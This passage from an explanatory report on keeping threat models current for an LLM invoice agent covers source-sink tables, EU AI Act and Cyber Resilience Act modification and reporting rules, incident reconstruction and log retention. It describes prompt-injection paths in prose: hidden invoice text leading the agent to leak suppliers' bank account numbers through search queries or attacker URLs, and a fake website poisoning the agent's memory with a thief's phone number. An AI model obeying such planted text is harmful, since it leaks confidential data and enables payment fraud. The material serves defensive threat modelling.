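T-07 assumes that the model may follow instructions in any text it reads, and the table of pairs assumes that every source can reach every sink, so both remain valid when the company changes models. Evidence that depends on how the old model behaved, such as a count of failed attacks, does not carry over to the new one.

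Permission changes are probably the easiest to miss, because they add nothing to the diagram. If an administrator lets the agent edit the supplier register for a weekend clean-up, T-07 is false until someone removes the permission.

### The invoice agent gains web search

Suppose the company lets the agent search the web to find suppliers' current postal addresses. Anyone can publish a web page, so the results are a new untrusted source, S5. S5 adds three pairs to the original table of four sources and three sinks, and each needs a decision.

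But the agent also has to send a query to a search company. The query leaves the invoice agent's company, so it is a fourth sink, K4, which all five sources can reach. The pair from the clerk's instruction needs no decision, but the other four do, because the emails, invoices and search results are untrusted and the register is confidential.

| | Pairs | Pairs that need a decision |
|---|---|---|
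| Before the change | 12 | 7 |
| Counting only the new source | 15 | 10 |
| Counting the new source and the new sink | 20 | 14 |

A team that counts only the source finds three of the seven new decisions. It also misses the most dangerous new path, from the register to the query (S4 to K4). An attacker could use hidden text in an invoice to make the agent check a list of suppliers' bank accounts online, and the agent would send the account numbers to the search company. If the agent can also open web pages, it could put the numbers in the address of a page on the attacker's server.

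The team's current table is larger because it includes the memory, the purchase orders and the model vendor. The change raises its total from 24 pairs to 35. The new source adds four pairs and the new sink adds seven.

The application can close most of the path by writing the query itself, using the supplier's registered name and the words "postal address". The company then declassifies only the name. Hostile text can still influence which supplier the agent looks up. The company can apply its decisions about emails to the search results, so no part of a payment request may come from a web page.

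The threat model also needs updating. The search company is a new outside party, and the query and the results are new data flows, so Microsoft's version of STRIDE adds eight questions to the original 60. The attacker in T-07 can now be anyone who can publish a web page, as well as "anyone who can email the company". The phone call that employees make before changing a bank account could also fail as a check. If they ask the agent for the number instead of using the one on file, a thief can publish a fake supplier website that lists his own number and answer the call.

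### When the law treats a change as a new product

Both EU acts use the term "substantial modification" for a change that legally turns a product into a new one. Schnurr explains that under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

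In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial. It's less clear whether retraining the model on the latest applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, would count as a substantial change.

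The Cyber Resilience Act's definition has the same structure but refers to that act's essential cybersecurity requirements. The Commission's guidance on it, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding, but authorities are likely to follow it. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, a change should be judged by its effect, not by the version number or the amount of code. Even a "stay logged in" option can matter, because it may expose new login tokens. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a security update can also be substantial if it introduces risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by materially altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach.

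If the company sold the invoice agent as installable software, adding web search would probably be a substantial modification, because it sends data to a new outside party and lets in text from strangers. Recital 39 of the act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives a new input element as an example of a change that can increase the risk. Adding web search might not be a substantial modification if the company had assessed it and designed the safeguards before the first release. The trace is useful evidence because it shows which flows are new and whether anyone had considered them.

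Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that after a substantial modification, manufacturers need not repeat tests or rewrite documentation for unaffected parts. For the invoice agent, test E-11 remains valid if the payment service hasn't changed, but the company needs new tests with hostile web pages. Manufacturers must keep the risk assessment and technical documentation up to date even when an update isn't substantial.

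There is less guidance on the AI Act's version. According to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Schnurr suggests using the method from the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. A provider would then ask whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or makes a known attack more likely or more damaging. The draft's thresholds wouldn't transfer well, because the AI Act also covers matters such as bias.

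### When a supplier updates the model without notice

Schnurr also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated it. The AI Act's definition makes no exception for changes the provider didn't know about, so a provider could be operating an unassessed system without realising it.

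A planned update can also cause trouble. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. The vendor recalibrates the scoring system under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the other systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers validated them for, so the combination may be more dangerous even though no single system has been substantially modified.

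A provider can reduce these problems in several ways:

- rent a fixed, dated version of the model, if the vendor offers one;
- require notice of changes in the written agreement with the vendor;
- cover model replacements in the initial conformity assessment, with tests that every new version must pass;
- run the same test cases every night and investigate sudden differences.

If the extraction model read 98 of 100 test invoices correctly yesterday and reads 85 correctly today, the vendor has probably changed something. This test wouldn't show whether the new version follows a particular hostile instruction, which is another reason to keep the important controls outside the model.

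The Cyber Resilience Act may treat a rented model differently from the manufacturer's own software. Schutzwerk explains that another company's generic storage service is normally not part of the product, but is still a dependency whose risks the manufacturer must assess. The same seems to apply to a rented general-purpose model.

### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose the company discovers in March that it has paid a thief instead of supplier 114. The investigator works backwards from the payment:

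1. The payment service took the account number from the register, as designed.
2. An employee had changed that account in February, after phoning what seemed to be the supplier.
3. The employee got the phone number from the agent.
4. The agent had read it from a memory note.
5. The agent had written the note in January, after reading a fake supplier website.

The account number was trusted all the way from the register to the payment, so a trace of that last step would show no taint. The weak point was the path from web search to memory (S5 to K3) and then to a person. The company had already recorded this danger when it allowed notes based on emails: "The note may mislead a person who reads it".

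The investigator can follow this path only if the logs contain enough detail:

| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The clerk's instruction, with the time and user | What someone asked the agent to do |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Which system acted |
| Every item the model read, with its source, label and hash | What could have influenced the output |
| Identifiers of notes written and read | How one session affected another |
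| Every tool request, with the origin of each argument | Where the data went |
| Results of checks, and what the approver's screen showed | Which controls the attack got past |
| Changes to the register, with the reason and the number called | What people did outside the agent |

A hash identifies an item but doesn't reveal its contents, so the company also has to store the text. The log is then confidential and contains hostile text. If the investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise the log, the assistant should have no tools that the hostile text could lead it to misuse.

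The investigator then works forwards from the fake website, looking for every session that read the page, every note based on it and every session that read those notes. This may reveal other suppliers whose details an employee changed, or another system that shares the agent's memory. Investigators can trace poisoned training data in the same way, using the table of datasets and models.

The team should copy the memory, logs and settings before it deletes the note. For high-risk systems, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

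Finally, the team corrects the threat register. T-07 already lists a deceived employee as its residual risk but omits the route through the agent's memory. The team adds that route, stops the agent from supplying phone numbers for verification, and writes a test that repeats the attack. The head of accounts must then decide again whether to accept the risk. The team should keep the old version of T-07 available, because an investigator may ask what the company believed in February.

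If the company sells the agent, the manager's acceptance of the residual risk isn't enough. Orrick notes that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must judge that risk against the level of security the law requires, not against its own risk tolerance or costs.

### Reporting deadlines

Only some successful attacks have to be reported. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities in a product and severe incidents that affect its security. While the invoice agent remains an in-house system, neither act requires the theft from the company to be reported.

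The periods below run from the moment the reporter becomes aware, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | | |
| Serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days |
| Death of a person | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 days |
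| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 5 days |
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | | |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| Severe security incident | Manufacturer | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month after the notification |

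The five-day deadline comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It would apply to the model vendor, not to a company that builds an agent on the vendor's model.

The AI Act's deadlines are upper limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the Digital Omnibus, they go to the AI Office instead if that office supervises the system. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours, takes over the provider's duties.

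Schutzwerk explains that the reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act starts when an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that someone is exploiting the vulnerability in the manufacturer's own product; a published flaw in a component isn't enough to start it. The manufacturer should record the time and the reason for its conclusion, because the EU's reporting platform opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The SEUXDR rehearsal didn't test this step, because the engineers had invented the vulnerability. The duty to report continues after the product's support period ends.

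### Retention periods

| Record | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | At least ten years after the product goes on the market, or the support period if longer |
| Automatically generated logs | At least six months, for providers and deployers that control them | No fixed period |

Keeping logs for six months can be too short for an agent with a memory. If the employee had relied on the note eight months after the agent wrote it, the log showing its origin might already have been deleted. The company should keep each session's log for as long as any note from that session exists, plus some time for an investigation. Logs often contain personal data, so the company also needs a justification for keeping them and a date for deleting them.

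### How quickly records go stale, and how to prevent it

Direct measurements of how quickly threat models go stale are hard to find, but researchers have studied software documentation in general. *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) found that engineers typically update documents later and less completely than managers recommend, although outdated documents often remain useful. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2024) found that most of the more than 3,000 GitHub projects it analysed had at some point contained documentation that referred to deleted code. An outdated manual may still explain most of a program, but a security record that omits one new path can lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion.

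Scheduled reviews are easy to plan, but they can leave the records out of date for months. If the team changes the agent twice a month and reviews the records once a year, then on average a change goes unrecorded for six months and the records omit about 12 changes.

Reviewing the records when the system changes closes this gap if someone recognises that a change requires a review. Schutzwerk recommends a short review before each release, covering which interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies changed, and whether the threat assessment is still accurate. The invoice agent's records show how a trigger can fail. Adding web search would prompt a review of T-07, which is due after any change to the tools, but not of F-02, whose trigger covers only the extraction model, the order system and the payment service. The table of pairs has no trigger, although web search affects it most.

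The team can also store the threat model with the code. Shostack (2026) mentions in *Appsec roundup* that people still do the threat modelling for Google's Chrome browser and record it in security.md files. For the invoice agent, such a file could list every tool, source, sink and permission in machine-readable form. At each build, a program would compare the list with the agent's actual settings and stop the release if they differed. A developer who added web search would then have to add S5 and K4 to the list before release.

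This check confirms only that the entries exist, so a developer in a hurry can write "validated" next to all eight new pairs and still pass. The program also can't detect a change on the vendor's servers or a new habit among employees, so the company still needs a scheduled review. Orrick similarly says that under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can't just repeat the same security tests at intervals, but must consider whether new threats require different ones. The invoice agent's yearly review could concentrate on what the build check can't detect, such as where employees get the phone numbers they call.
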